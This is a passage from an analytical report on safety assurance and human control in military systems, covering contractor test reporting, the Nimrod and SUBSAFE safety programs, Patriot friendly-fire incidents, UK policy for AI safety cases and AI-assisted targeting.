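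Ghoshroy had agreed to the report before publication, though he said he was pressured to, and he wrote that GAO's inspector general later found only minor problems. But GAO had conceded that nobody could document the August disclosures. The change of question also matters because a contractor that tells its project office what it left out has a good defense against a charge of fraud. The project office, however, told GAO that it did not pass the problems on to others in the department, so more senior officials could have read that the test was a success without learning about the missing data.

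On the public evidence, the contractors selected data and were slow to say so in writing, but it has not been proven that they falsified any. Better rules could have settled much of the argument at the time. If Boeing and TRW had listed before the flight the signals they would exclude, nobody would have had to guess at their motives. The project office could also have given the complete recording to a team that did its own processing. Instead, it relied on what officials called "insight" rather than oversight, with one engineer at Boeing who had no authority to give technical direction. Boeing saw its duty as checking that TRW's analyses seemed reasonable.

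### Bradken's submarine steel

Elaine Thomas, director of metallurgy at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified test results for steel castings used in submarine hulls. Bradken, the Navy's leading supplier of such castings, bought the foundry in 2008. The Navy required the steel to be strong and tough enough to survive events such as a collision, and laboratory tests checked whether it was. When castings failed these tests, Thomas changed the numbers. She did this for more than 240 productions of steel over 32 years, about half of what the foundry made for the Navy, according to the Department of Justice's *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing* (2022). The steel went into 30 submarines.

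Many of the altered results came from toughness tests at minus 100 degrees Fahrenheit. Thomas told an investigator that she may have changed them because she thought the temperature was "a stupid requirement," HeraldNet reported from the criminal complaint. Steel becomes more brittle as it cools, so a test far colder than any seawater can expose a casting that has little margin against a sudden blow. If the requirement was excessive, the Navy's engineers could have relaxed it or granted a waiver, and they would then have known which submarines contained the weaker steel. The judge called it "a crime of pride and ego" and sentenced her to 30 months in prison.

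The fraud was exposed in May 2017, when a metallurgist preparing to take over from Thomas noticed altered test cards. Court filings contain no evidence that Bradken's managers knew before then. The company told the Navy about the discrepancies but then suggested that they were not the result of fraud, and it later admitted that these statements had hindered the Navy's investigation. Bradken paid $10.9 million in a settlement and avoided prosecution by agreeing to reforms, including a laboratory records system with controls against fraud (Department of Justice, *Bradken Inc. pays $10.8 million to settle False Claims Act allegations*, 2020). By early 2022 the Navy had spent nearly $14 million and 50,000 engineering hours assessing the parts and the danger to the submarines.

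Investigators could prove the fraud because the foundry's internal records differed from the results Thomas had certified. Anyone with access to both could have compared them years earlier. The same comparison would have revealed nothing improper at TRW, where the reported numbers may all have been accurate. To catch selective reporting, a buyer needs the complete data and the reason for each exclusion.

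### Frontier models and newer defense firms

DefenseScoop asked the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office how it had vetted the four AI laboratories' models before the July 2025 awards (*Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*). An official answered that the department would assess opportunities and risks as part of the prototyping work and was using "risk management practices", but declined to elaborate. Anthropic said it did rigorous safety testing and cited a certification and its standing on public leaderboards, but gave no details of any tests with the department. The other three companies did not respond.

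The department may have done more than it disclosed, and it could reasonably choose companies to build a prototype and test the result later. Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, accepted that some research projects need no prior evaluation, but argued that these awards were different because their stated purpose was to address critical national security challenges. She also warned that experiments are risky too, for example if outsiders extract military data that engineers used to adjust a model. Jack Shanahan, the former head of the Pentagon's AI center, thought officials should simply have said that they would study the companies' testing and do their own.

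Public leaderboards have some of the weaknesses of TRW's test. A company can cite the ones where it does well, which amounts to choosing favorable conditions. If a model's training data included questions like those in the test, a high score may be a poor measure of how the model handles an unfamiliar intelligence report. Shanahan pointed out that the government could check more for itself if it had the model's weights, the numbers that encode what the model has learned, but Anthropic told DefenseScoop that it does not share them. Without the weights, testers can still try the model on their own cases, but they depend on the company to confirm which version they are testing.

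Khlaaf saw the 2025 cuts to the central operational test office as a sign that the Pentagon wanted to adopt AI faster and with less rigor. The office concentrates on major programs, so it might not have overseen a prototype of this size. But a smaller office can offer less help when a prototype becomes a system that troops rely on. Gledhill noted that technology companies were meanwhile lobbying to change how the Pentagon makes purchases.

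Newer defense firms defend a different approach, which is to build quickly, test often and expect failures. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that more than a dozen Navy drone boats using Anduril's software had stopped responding during an exercise off California that May. It also reported that a ground test had damaged the engine of the company's uncrewed jet, and that a test of its drone interceptor had started a fire in Oregon. Anduril replied that it fails often because it learns from failing early. An Army memo from September 2025 rated a prototype battlefield network from Anduril, Palantir and other companies as a very high security risk, because the Army could not control which users saw what or verify that the software was secure. The Army said it had since dealt with the problems, Anduril called the memo outdated, and Palantir denied that the weaknesses were in its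 own platform.

Anduril's argument is right for developmental testing. An engine that breaks on the ground may save an aircraft later, and a company that punished its engineers for every failure would encourage them to hide failures. The drone boats are a harder case because Navy sailors were working with them at sea, where a failure can hurt people who did not agree to be part of an experiment. The argument also depends on somebody checking the repaired product before a unit relies on it, and the company that made the repair should not be the only one checking.

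To test a language model, the program office could prepare realistic military cases that the laboratory has never seen. It could decide in advance which results it would exclude, and keep every output. To meet the Pentagon's 30-day deadline for getting new models to users, it would need to prepare the cases before the model came out.

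## Why one safety program became paperwork and another did not

In March 2005 the British Ministry of Defence completed a safety case for the Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft that had entered service in 1969. A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Eighteen months later a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The US Navy's submarine safety program, SUBSAFE, also runs on signed documents, yet in the program's first 40 years the Navy lost no SUBSAFE-certified submarines. Both programs relied on contractors, and in both, the managers responsible for safety also had budgets to meet.

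### What a safety case adds

The American safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, lists analyses for a program to perform. With a safety case, the people responsible for a system can choose their methods, but they must explain why the results, taken together, mean that the system is safe enough.

The approach spread through British industry after a 1974 law replaced many detailed workplace rules with general goals, because regulators could not write rules as fast as technology changed. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* traces this history. Safety cases became compulsory on offshore platforms after an explosion destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988 and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry, described a safety case as the way an operator demonstrates "to itself" that its activities are safe.

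For the invented targeting aid, the main claim might be that the aid is safe enough to propose attacks on vehicles on rural roads in daylight. Narrower claims would support it, for example that operators reject at least 95 percent of false targets, and each would be listed with its trial results. A reader could then see that nobody had tested the aid at night, or that the 95 percent figure came from rested operators. Such gaps would be harder to see in a hazard log with a signature beside each entry.

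The weakness is that the people who write the argument usually want the system approved. Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York whose work the manual summarizes, warned of the "apologetic safety case," which is started after the design is final. By then changes are too expensive, so the writers can only explain why each shortcoming does not matter. Kelly also pointed out that organizations train people to write safety cases but often forget to train anyone to challenge them.

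### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, Nimrod XV230 had just refueled in the air when its crew received warnings of fire and smoke. The fire was in a part of the lower fuselage that nobody could reach in flight, and the aircraft exploded about six minutes after the first warning. The government appointed Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate the wider causes, and he published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009.

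Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had reached a hot-air duct, most likely after overflowing from a tank during refueling. The danger had built up in three steps. The manufacturer installed the duct in about 1969, its successor extended the hot-air system in about 1979, and permanent in-flight refueling equipment followed in about 1989. The Military Aviation Authority considers it at least as likely as not that no component failed. An engineer looking only for parts that might break could therefore have missed the hazard. Finding it required asking where overflowing fuel would go and what it might touch.

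BAE Systems, the successor to the companies that designed the Nimrod, carried out the first two phases of the safety case. The ministry's project team, the British equivalent of a program office, carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defense technology company, was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

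BAE Systems left 40 percent of the hazards "open", meaning that nobody had yet shown they were under control, and 30 percent "unclassified", meaning that they had no risk rating. Hazard H73, the risk of a fire around the hot-air duct, was both open and unclassified. For many of the open hazards, the company only vaguely recommended further work.

An unfinished hazard list can be useful if it shows the customer where to look next, and leaving it unfinished is not misconduct. But Haddon-Cave found that at handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had completed the task properly, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open or unclassified.

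The customer could have discovered this by reading the reports. The project team had a relatively junior person manage the work without adequate supervision, and it did not read the reports carefully. QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed representative to the critical meeting and later signed off on the work without reading any of the reports. The project team then rated the outstanding hazards itself and called H73 "tolerable", so the ministry accepted a catastrophic risk without understanding it.

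The safety case also described an aircraft that did not exist. The Military Aviation Authority lists these errors about the area where the fire started and the equipment around it:

| Statement in the safety case | The actual aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the area. | The area had neither. |
| The hot-air duct was in use only while the engines were starting. | Crews used it routinely throughout flight. |
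| Insulation kept the duct's surface cooler than the air inside. | The insulation had gaps, and some sections were bare or in poor condition. |
| A fuel coupling would leak about once in a million flying hours. | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988 and, by 2006, about once a fortnight on operational aircraft. |

Anyone who flew or maintained Nimrods could have corrected most of these statements. But the operators at RAF Kinloss, the aircraft's base, did not know the original safety case existed. It was fully accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site.

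Haddon-Cave blamed a general assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Long service exposes common faults, but it is much weaker evidence about a rare combination of events, especially when the aircraft is getting older and being used more heavily. In November 2004, while work on the safety case was still under way, part of the hot-air system ruptured on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a "wake up call". But people who already believed the aircraft was safe had little reason to examine the argument, and they came to treat the safety case as paperwork.

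The ministry had meanwhile made careful work harder. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the review, describes a 1998 report that warned of a conflict between shrinking resources and growing demands on the Nimrod force. Its concerns were dismissed in notes of a meeting as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". The logistics organization then set out to cut its costs by 20 percent in about five years. The ministry abolished the post of chief engineer of the RAF and lost the flight safety inspectorate that had produced the warning. A former senior officer recalled that ambitious officers once had to be on top of airworthiness, but by 2004 they had to be on top of the budget. The project team's leader said he felt "abandoned" after the ministry removed a layer of supervision above him. Haddon-Cave accepted that these pressures partly explained the failures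 of the team's leaders, but he did not excuse them.

BAE Systems apologized "unreservedly" and accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures, according to *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*, reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. This account was milder than Haddon-Cave's finding of deliberate nondisclosure. He said the company had been "in denial" throughout his review, according to a news story archived by News Sniffer. *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*, from the same center, recorded the company's claim that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined". That was a fair point about the fuel, since most of the wreckage had disappeared and the coroner disagreed with Haddon-Cave about where the fuel came from. But the safety case was wrong about the insulation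 and the fire suppression system, and the wreckage wasn't needed to establish that. QinetiQ asked for time to study the report and promised to learn from it.

Haddon-Cave recommended that the ministry write its own safety cases, keep them short, and call them "risk cases", so that writers would look for reasons why a system might be dangerous. The ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority to regulate its aircraft. The name "risk case" did not catch on, and the authority recognized that safety cases were still "all too often" collections of evidence with no argument connecting it.

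### SUBSAFE

On April 10, 1963, the submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive, killing all 129 people aboard. Sullivan (2003) gave Congress the Navy's best reconstruction in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*. The submarine had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to sea pressure. During its last stay in a shipyard, inspectors tried a new ultrasonic test on the joints, but they checked only 145 because the testing was not allowed to delay the vessel. About 14 percent of those were substandard. If the rest were similar, the Thresher had more than 400 substandard joints. The Navy believes that at least one failed and flooded the engine room, and that salt water shorted out equipment and the reactor shut down. It believes that ice then blocked the air pipes that should have emptied the ballast tanks.

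The Navy created SUBSAFE less than two months after the Thresher sank and gave it a narrow purpose. It covers only the submarine's ability to keep water out and to recover if water gets in. Other programs deal with fire, weapons and the reactor, and SUBSAFE does not try to ensure that the submarine completes its mission. Engineers mark on diagrams which structures and components SUBSAFE covers. The purpose has been stable, and *A Culture of Safety* (Eccles, 2014) described it in nearly the same terms half a century after the sinking.

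Inside the boundary, certification depends on what the Navy calls objective quality evidence. A welder or tester records the work on a form and signs to confirm that it met the requirements. Reviewers who did not do the work check the record, and the Navy keeps it for the life of the submarine. Sullivan told Congress that the Navy cannot certify work that lacks this evidence, even if an excellent welder did it perfectly. A repair inside the boundary needs written authorization, and the people who do the work and test it must sign before the component is certified again.

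Three separate offices share control:

- Program managers look after cost and schedule and must comply with the safety requirements.
- A technical authority sets those requirements, and only engineers it has formally appointed can approve a departure from them.
- A safety and quality office manages the program and audits everyone who does the work.

Before a submarine's sea trials, the official who certifies it must settle any dissent and confirm that all parties agree. A second review follows the trials. A program manager who wants to skip an inspection therefore has to convince an engineer who works for somebody else. The Pentagon's recent reforms do nearly the opposite by making the experts who certify systems accountable to program leaders.

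The auditors check the records of individual submarines and inspect a sample of the installed equipment. They also visit shipyards, contractors and the Navy's own headquarters to watch work in progress. Staff must attend annual training about the Thresher, and the training includes a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing. Many designers and senior managers, including some from the contractors, go to sea on the trials.

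Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines for reasons other than combat, about one every three years. At that rate it would have lost about 13 more by the time Sullivan testified. It lost one, the USS Scorpion in 1968, which SUBSAFE had not certified. The Navy believes the program would not have prevented that loss. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* calls the program "wildly successful". The drop is too large to be luck, but SUBSAFE may not be the only cause. The earlier period includes the primitive submarines of the First World War, and later submarines also had better designs, navigation and rescue equipment.

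SUBSAFE nearly became paperwork, as the Nimrod safety case did. In the mid-1980s, auditors found discrepancies in certified areas, and some of the program's components failed. The Navy's chief engineer appointed a group of senior specialists to investigate. They found that people had grown complacent after years of success and had begun to treat standards as goals instead of requirements. The Navy had already made the safety and quality office independent in 1985, and it concluded from the reviews that such offices need real authority and freedom from outside pressure.

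Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer, presents SUBSAFE as a successful safety program in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). She developed the hazard analysis technique that the Army's aviation safety office tried on its new helicopters. She treats safety as a problem of control. An organization under pressure tends to drift toward greater risk, so it needs ways to notice the drift and people with the power to correct it. The 1980s reviews are a good example, because the Navy corrected the program before a certified submarine sank.

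### Normalization of deviance

Diane Vaughan, a sociologist, described a similar drift in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after hot gas escaped through a joint in a booster rocket that the contractor Morton Thiokol had built. Rubber seals were supposed to keep the gas in. Engineers had found damaged seals after earlier flights. The design did not allow for such damage, but the engineers analyzed it and decided that enough margin remained, so NASA and Thiokol accepted it for years. Each safe return made the next flight easier to approve. On the night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers warned that cold weather could make the seals less reliable, but their managers overruled them. Vaughan called the gradual acceptance of seal damage the normalization of deviance. People get used to a departure from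 the standard because nothing bad has happened, and they may follow every official procedure while doing so.

Haddon-Cave (2013), in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, applied Vaughan's phrase "normalization of deviance" to the Nimrod's fuel leaks, which had caused no alarm in the 1970s and 1980s. The phrase fits the leaks well but the safety case less well. Thiokol's engineers had studied the damaged seals and argued about them, whereas the people who signed off BAE Systems' work didn't know how many hazards the company had left open, because it had not told them and they had not read the reports properly. They could hardly have grown used to a problem they had never noticed. Concealment and neglect are simpler explanations, and they call for different remedies, because a course on organizational drift won't help a reviewer who does not open the report.

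Vaughan's idea applies better to SUBSAFE in the 1980s, when a long run without losses led people to relax their standards. It does not explain why the Navy recovered. One plausible reason is that the auditors compared the work with a written requirement. If they had compared it with the previous year's work, a slow decline would have been much harder to see.

### Which differences mattered

The most important difference was probably what happened when evidence was missing. The ministry's project team signed off BAE Systems' work on the Nimrod with 40 percent of the hazards open, then rated those hazards itself on an inadequate basis. The incomplete file caused the Nimrod's managers no trouble until people died. Under SUBSAFE, a missing record prevents certification until someone finds it, repeats the work, or persuades the technical authority to approve an exception, so an incomplete file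 is an immediate problem for the program manager.

The Navy can be this strict because SUBSAFE covers so little. If every pump and radio needed the same evidence, few submarines would sail on time, and officials would probably start granting exceptions routinely. The Nimrod safety case, by contrast, covered the whole aircraft. Haddon-Cave complained that safety cases in general gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, which makes a hazard like H73 easier to overlook.

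But SUBSAFE's methods might not have saved the Nimrod. Signed records are good at showing that a part matches its design, and the Nimrod's parts may all have matched theirs. The danger came from how three design decisions, made over 20 years, interacted. The ministry used its safety case badly, but the method was suitable. A good safety case should be better than signed records at finding such interactions, because writing one requires arguing that the whole aircraft is safe.

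Independence helped only where it came with authority and effort. QinetiQ was independent of BAE Systems, but it advised the project team and never clarified its role. Haddon-Cave's summary does not suggest that anyone had to pressure it into signing. The submarine cannot go to sea without approval from the Navy's technical authority, so the authority does not depend on the program manager to ask for its opinion.

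The Navy's staff also had personal reasons to take the work seriously, because they knew what had happened to the Thresher and some of them would be aboard for the first dive. The Nimrod's record encouraged people to take the work lightly.

Two cases cannot establish how much each of these differences contributed. Both are well known because of how they turned out, the Nimrod for a disaster and SUBSAFE for its success. Other programs may have had all of SUBSAFE's features and still failed, or neglected their paperwork and been lucky. The Nimrod itself went decades before this kind of fire destroyed an aircraft in September 2006, and anyone judging it only by that record would have called it safe until then.

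The source on the Nimrod is also more independent than the one on SUBSAFE. An outsider investigated the Nimrod for two years and criticized 10 people. The main public account of SUBSAFE used here comes from an admiral whose office set the program's technical requirements, and he did not tell Congress how much it cost or how often it approved exceptions. He described nothing like the ministry's cuts, so the Navy may have faced less pressure. SUBSAFE's dependence on honest records is also a weakness. Falsified steel tests at Bradken's foundry went undetected for decades while the program was in force.

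### Safety cases for military AI

Britain has since extended the approach to AI. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, is its main policy for adopting AI safely and responsibly. According to AGORA's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), the policy is based on five principles: human centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability.

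*Implementing Dependable AI in Defence*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, explains that under JSP 936 the risks from an AI component go into the safety case for the wider system. Teams must also show that the AI performs reliably in the conditions it was designed for, and keep monitoring it in use. Suppliers must demonstrate their competence and provide assurance for their products, including by showing where the data came from and that the product complies with the ministry's policies.

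Putting AI risks in the wider safety case makes sense because a model is safe or unsafe only in a particular use. A laboratory that sells a general-purpose model does not know which roads a drone will search or how many targets its operator will face. It can supply test results and describe known weaknesses, but the integrator and the armed forces have to write most of the argument. They may misunderstand the model if they work without the laboratory's engineers, and a laboratory that writes the argument without the operators may describe the system differently from how it is used, as BAE Systems did with the hot-air duct.

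AI laboratories may find the provenance requirement difficult to meet. A company that trained a small vehicle recognizer can list its images and who labeled them, but a laboratory that trained a model on an enormous amount of text may be unable or unwilling to provide a comparable record. The safety case should then list the missing information as an open hazard and describe the tests or limits that will compensate for it. Accepting a general assurance from the supplier instead would repeat the mistake of the 2004 handover meetings.

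Even a cooperative supplier cannot provide everything a conventional safety case requires. The Military Aviation Authority's *MAA RN 2025/04* (2025) warns that AI differs from traditional software in its detailed requirements and how engineers verify them, and that the resulting risks may be hard to quantify. The authority says it cannot yet prescribe a solution without "architectural mitigation", which means designing the rest of the system to contain the AI's mistakes. For the targeting aid, a separate conventional program could block any attack outside an approved area, whatever the model proposed. Engineers can test that program by established methods, but it would not protect a family driving inside the area.

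Some of the guidance is also hard for suppliers to obtain. A second part of JSP 936 contains a toolkit for assessing ethical risks, but according to *Supporting Resources*, a web page from a research project on military AI ethics, it is not publicly available and readers should ask a contact at the ministry or its research laboratory. Cockburn and Farrow's *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (2026) examines the practical difficulties of implementing the published part. Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence*, another law firm's analysis, predicts that ordinary commercial terms will come under strain when a supplier's limits conflict with fast procurement and operational needs.

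The ministry could borrow SUBSAFE's rule about evidence without copying the whole program, and apply it to a few functions that must not fail, such as the lock that prevents an attack without approval. For each function, the supplier and the integrator would have to provide the exact version of the software, the complete test results, and the name of the person who checked them. The ministry would not approve the system if any of these were missing. If the model were replaced, the approval would lapse until someone had repeated the tests that the change could affect, as with a repair on a submarine. That would be expensive for a laboratory that updates its models every few months. It would also slow down a ministry that wants to adopt AI "at pace", so the people who can grant exceptions should not also be responsible for the schedule.

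## What the human operator can do once the system is fielded

A weapon can pass every test of human control and still give its operator little control. The hypothetical targeting aid's approval step could work perfectly while the operator has no real chance to refuse. The best-documented real example is the US Army's Patriot air defense system, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, even though trained people were at the controls both times.

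### How the Patriot came to fire by itself

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station where operators watch a screen. Software classifies each object the radar finds, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile, and displays it as a symbol. In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only when an operator authorizes it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it.

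*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a system from the early 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles. Hawley is an Army engineering psychologist who worked with the Patriot for more than 35 years. Safeguard's designers could accept a high risk of error because the system would fire only in a nuclear war, at objects near the edge of space. The Patriot operates in lower airspace, where friendly aircraft fly. When the Army first fielded it in 1984, official guidance was that crews should not use automatic mode.

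Patriot crews began using the system's automatic mode in the 1991 Gulf War, because Iraqi Scud missiles arrived too quickly for a person to direct each step of an interception. The Army was very confident in the system after the war. Official statistics credited it with destroying 79 percent of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia, but *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) cites a congressional report that put the success rate against all Scuds below 9 percent. The Army then shortened operators' training and staffed the batteries with less experienced crews.

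### Two friendly aircraft

Late on March 22, 2003, a British Tornado jet was descending toward its base in Kuwait. To a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles, the jet appeared on the display as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight at them. The crew sent an electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing the pilot and navigator.

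The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the board of inquiry's findings. The Patriot's software identified anti-radiation missiles by very broad criteria, based on missiles from all over the world instead of the ones Iraq was known to have, and the Tornado's descent met those criteria. The Tornado's transponder should have answered the Patriot's identification query, but it had a fault that the aircrew did not know about. The battery could have tried a second, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the Patriot crew could reach headquarters only through a neighboring battery. If the Patriot crew had waited before firing, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path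 changed.

The board listed "autonomous" operation among the causes, but it used the word to mean that the battery was largely cut off from headquarters. People made the decision to fire. US Central Command found that they had followed their procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

As a safeguard, commanders then put the launchers on standby while leaving the batteries in automatic mode, so that someone would check again before anything fired. On April 2, radar interference created a false ballistic missile on the screen. The officer directing the battalion's batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley believes the officer wanted only to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. As soon as one launcher was ready, it fired. The interceptor searched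 for the false missile but hit a US Navy F-18 instead, killing the pilot.

Between these two incidents, the instruments in an American F-16 warned the pilot that a radar had locked onto the aircraft. The pilot fired on the radar's battery, which turned out to be a Patriot.

### What investigators found and what changed

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in the war and found three main weaknesses. The encrypted identification system worked very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. The air defense systems shared too little information, so a battery could be "very much alone." And the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack better than the war its crews were fighting.

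Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions in a month when the Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles, or more than 4,000 missions for each missile. If all of the roughly 60 Patriot units had seen every flight, they would have made about 2.5 million observations, and an error rate of one in a million would have produced two or three misidentified aircraft. Patriots with very good software could therefore still shoot down friendly aircraft, and crews had learned to trust the software even when they most needed to question it.

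After the F-18 was lost, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defense. Hawley thought this effectively removed the Patriot from combat, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get permission. The Army later added oversight to its engagement decisions, included similar incidents in training, and taught crews to question the software's classifications. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control, which would require new software, displays, and training. The British board's reviewing officer recommended that every aircraft test its transponder with a ground station or other authority after takeoff.

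Hawley was still dissatisfied 14 years later. Training was not much longer, and the Army moved operators to other jobs before they became proficient. During tests of new software, crews still made similar mistakes when something unexpected happened. Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992, so he had a personal interest in showing that he had been right. But the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board also criticized training that taught crews to trust the system, which makes his account more credible.

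### Five conditions for control

Boardman and McNeish, of Britain's defense science laboratory, emphasize in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle* that human control is a matter of degree. They describe six aspects of control that a NATO team identified: freedom to choose between courses of action, the ability to change the system's behavior, enough time, an understanding of the situation, an understanding of the system, and the ability to predict what it will do. Bode and Watts stress understanding and the ability to question the machine's choices. The Patriot incidents suggest five practical conditions for human control.

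The operator needs enough time to stop the attack after seeing the evidence. A specification can guarantee a number of seconds, but the Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado had a minute beforehand, and it helped them little because they had been trained to engage early. Waiting might have saved the aircraft, but nothing in their procedures encouraged them to wait.

Operators need independent information as much as they need time, since extra time is of little use without new information to examine. The Patriot crew's two pieces of evidence, the missile symbol and the aircraft's silence, were not independent, because the software had already counted the silence as a sign that the object was hostile. The crew's check repeated part of the software's analysis, so one broken transponder caused errors in both.

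Operators also have to understand the system well enough to predict what it will do next. The officer in the F-18 case was using a safeguard whose effect depended on a setting at another unit. According to Bode and Watts, the Army knew that the Patriot sometimes misclassified objects, but treated this as a software problem that would soon be solved and did not tell crews. A program office could measure operators' understanding by pausing a simulation and asking them what the system will do if nobody intervenes.

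A "reject" button does not give operators real authority to refuse if they are under pressure to approve. A Patriot crew was permitted to shoot, and might die if it held its fire against a real anti-radiation missile. With the targeting aid, the pressure could come from the design. If approval takes one click and refusal takes a written explanation, a tired operator will refuse less often. The software might also offer a refused target to a second operator, which would let a commander keep asking until somebody agreed. The specification should cover both cases, and the operator's superiors should not count refusals as poor performance.

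An operator with too many targets to review may approve them without looking, and one who has seen nothing unusual for hours may stop paying attention. Major General Michael Vane, the commander at the Army's air defense school, asked how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley thinks it is unrealistic to expect people to do this reliably.

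Operators also catch more errors in trials than in service, where they get bored. If half the targets in a two-hour trial are false, operators expect errors and look for them. If one in 100 is false in service, an operator may see none on a quiet shift, and operators will probably catch a smaller share than they did in the trial. Testers could get a more realistic catch rate by hiding occasional false targets in long exercises, though they would need many more hours of testing to include enough of these.

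### Twenty-eight air defense systems

To find out whether the Patriot's problems were unusual, Bode and Watts cataloged 28 air defense systems that at least 60 countries have operated. The catalog includes 11 short-range systems, 11 that defend a wider area, and six designed to defend against ballistic missiles. They drew on manufacturers' marketing, government press releases, research reports, news stories and existing databases. They also studied the Patriot incidents and the destruction of three airliners in detail.

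The catalog has two rough measures of how much an operator can do in automatic mode: how quickly the system can fire after detecting a target, and how many targets it can handle at once. Several short-range systems, including the French Crotale and the Dutch Goalkeeper, reportedly respond in about six seconds. Russia's S-400 takes nine or ten seconds and can reportedly engage up to 36 targets at once. Bode and Watts concluded that decades of upgrades had gradually turned operators from controllers into supervisors. Supervising is extremely difficult when something goes wrong, even though it looks like a small job.

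They then claimed more broadly that building and using these systems has lowered the standard of human control that governments consider acceptable. Governments did not announce this change, because each upgrade changed only a little. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, provided good evidence for the claim in 2020, when it described two automated air defense systems as seeming to stay within the bounds of meaningful human control. If even campaigners accept a few seconds of supervision, the standard may have fallen.

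The catalog is weaker evidence. Manufacturers have reasons to advertise short response times, and a system that can fire in six seconds may usually operate in a slower mode. Bode and Watts acknowledge that rules of engagement are often secret and call their entries indicative, not definitive. Their detailed cases are all disasters, which can show how control fails but not how often. Governments may also have accepted the lower standard only for weapons that stop incoming missiles. Directive 3000.09 exempts some of these weapons from senior review but does not exempt weapons that choose human targets, which suggests US officials still see a difference. Bode and Watts's claim is therefore convincing for air defense but unproven for other weapons.

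### Who gets the blame

Boardman and McNeish use "nominal human control" for an arrangement in which a person is included mainly to satisfy a policy but has little or no power over the result. Hawley describes the same arrangement in air defense systems, which were supposed to operate under "positive human control." Nobody had clearly defined that phrase, and officials accepted "a warm body at the system's control station" as meeting the requirement.

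An operator who had limited control over an accident may still be blamed for it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called someone in this position a "moral crumple zone." A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's comparison, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the automated system and the organizations behind it.

After the F-18 incident, the Army's board of inquiry recommended an official reprimand for the officer who had ordered the launchers to ready, because the officer had not ended the engagement after the missile launched. Hawley considered the recommendation unfair and based on hindsight. The officer's order was a mistake, but other people had designed a mode in which "ready" meant "fire," and had shortened the training that might have prevented the confusion.

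The pattern recurred in January 2020, when an Iranian crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 and killed 176 people. Iran's foreign minister blamed human error. The Iranian military said the crew had about ten seconds to interpret the radar data and could not reach its superiors for authorization.

A contractor can benefit in two ways when an operator has only nominal control over a system. Under the Pentagon's safety standard, a human approval step can reduce the analysis the contractor has to do before delivery. After an accident, the contractor can also use that step to blame the operator. An investigator can check whether the blame is fair by asking for evidence that operators could do what the design required. If nobody tested this, the people who accepted the system share responsibility for the accident.

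### Maven in the Iran campaign

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. According to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), their forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. They had help from Maven, Palantir's targeting platform.

The first figure averages one target every 86 seconds, but that isn't necessarily how long anyone had to review each one. Planners may have selected many of the targets before the war, and different teams can work at the same time. If 50 teams had shared 1,000 targets over 24 hours, each team would have had 72 minutes per target. To judge how good the review was, outsiders would need to know how many people did it, how long they took, and how many targets they rejected.

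Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely worked as programmed, but that the people using them may have been unable to keep up. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, said the military was using such systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. That goal makes it harder for people to keep up, because software can add targets much faster than an army can train people to check them.

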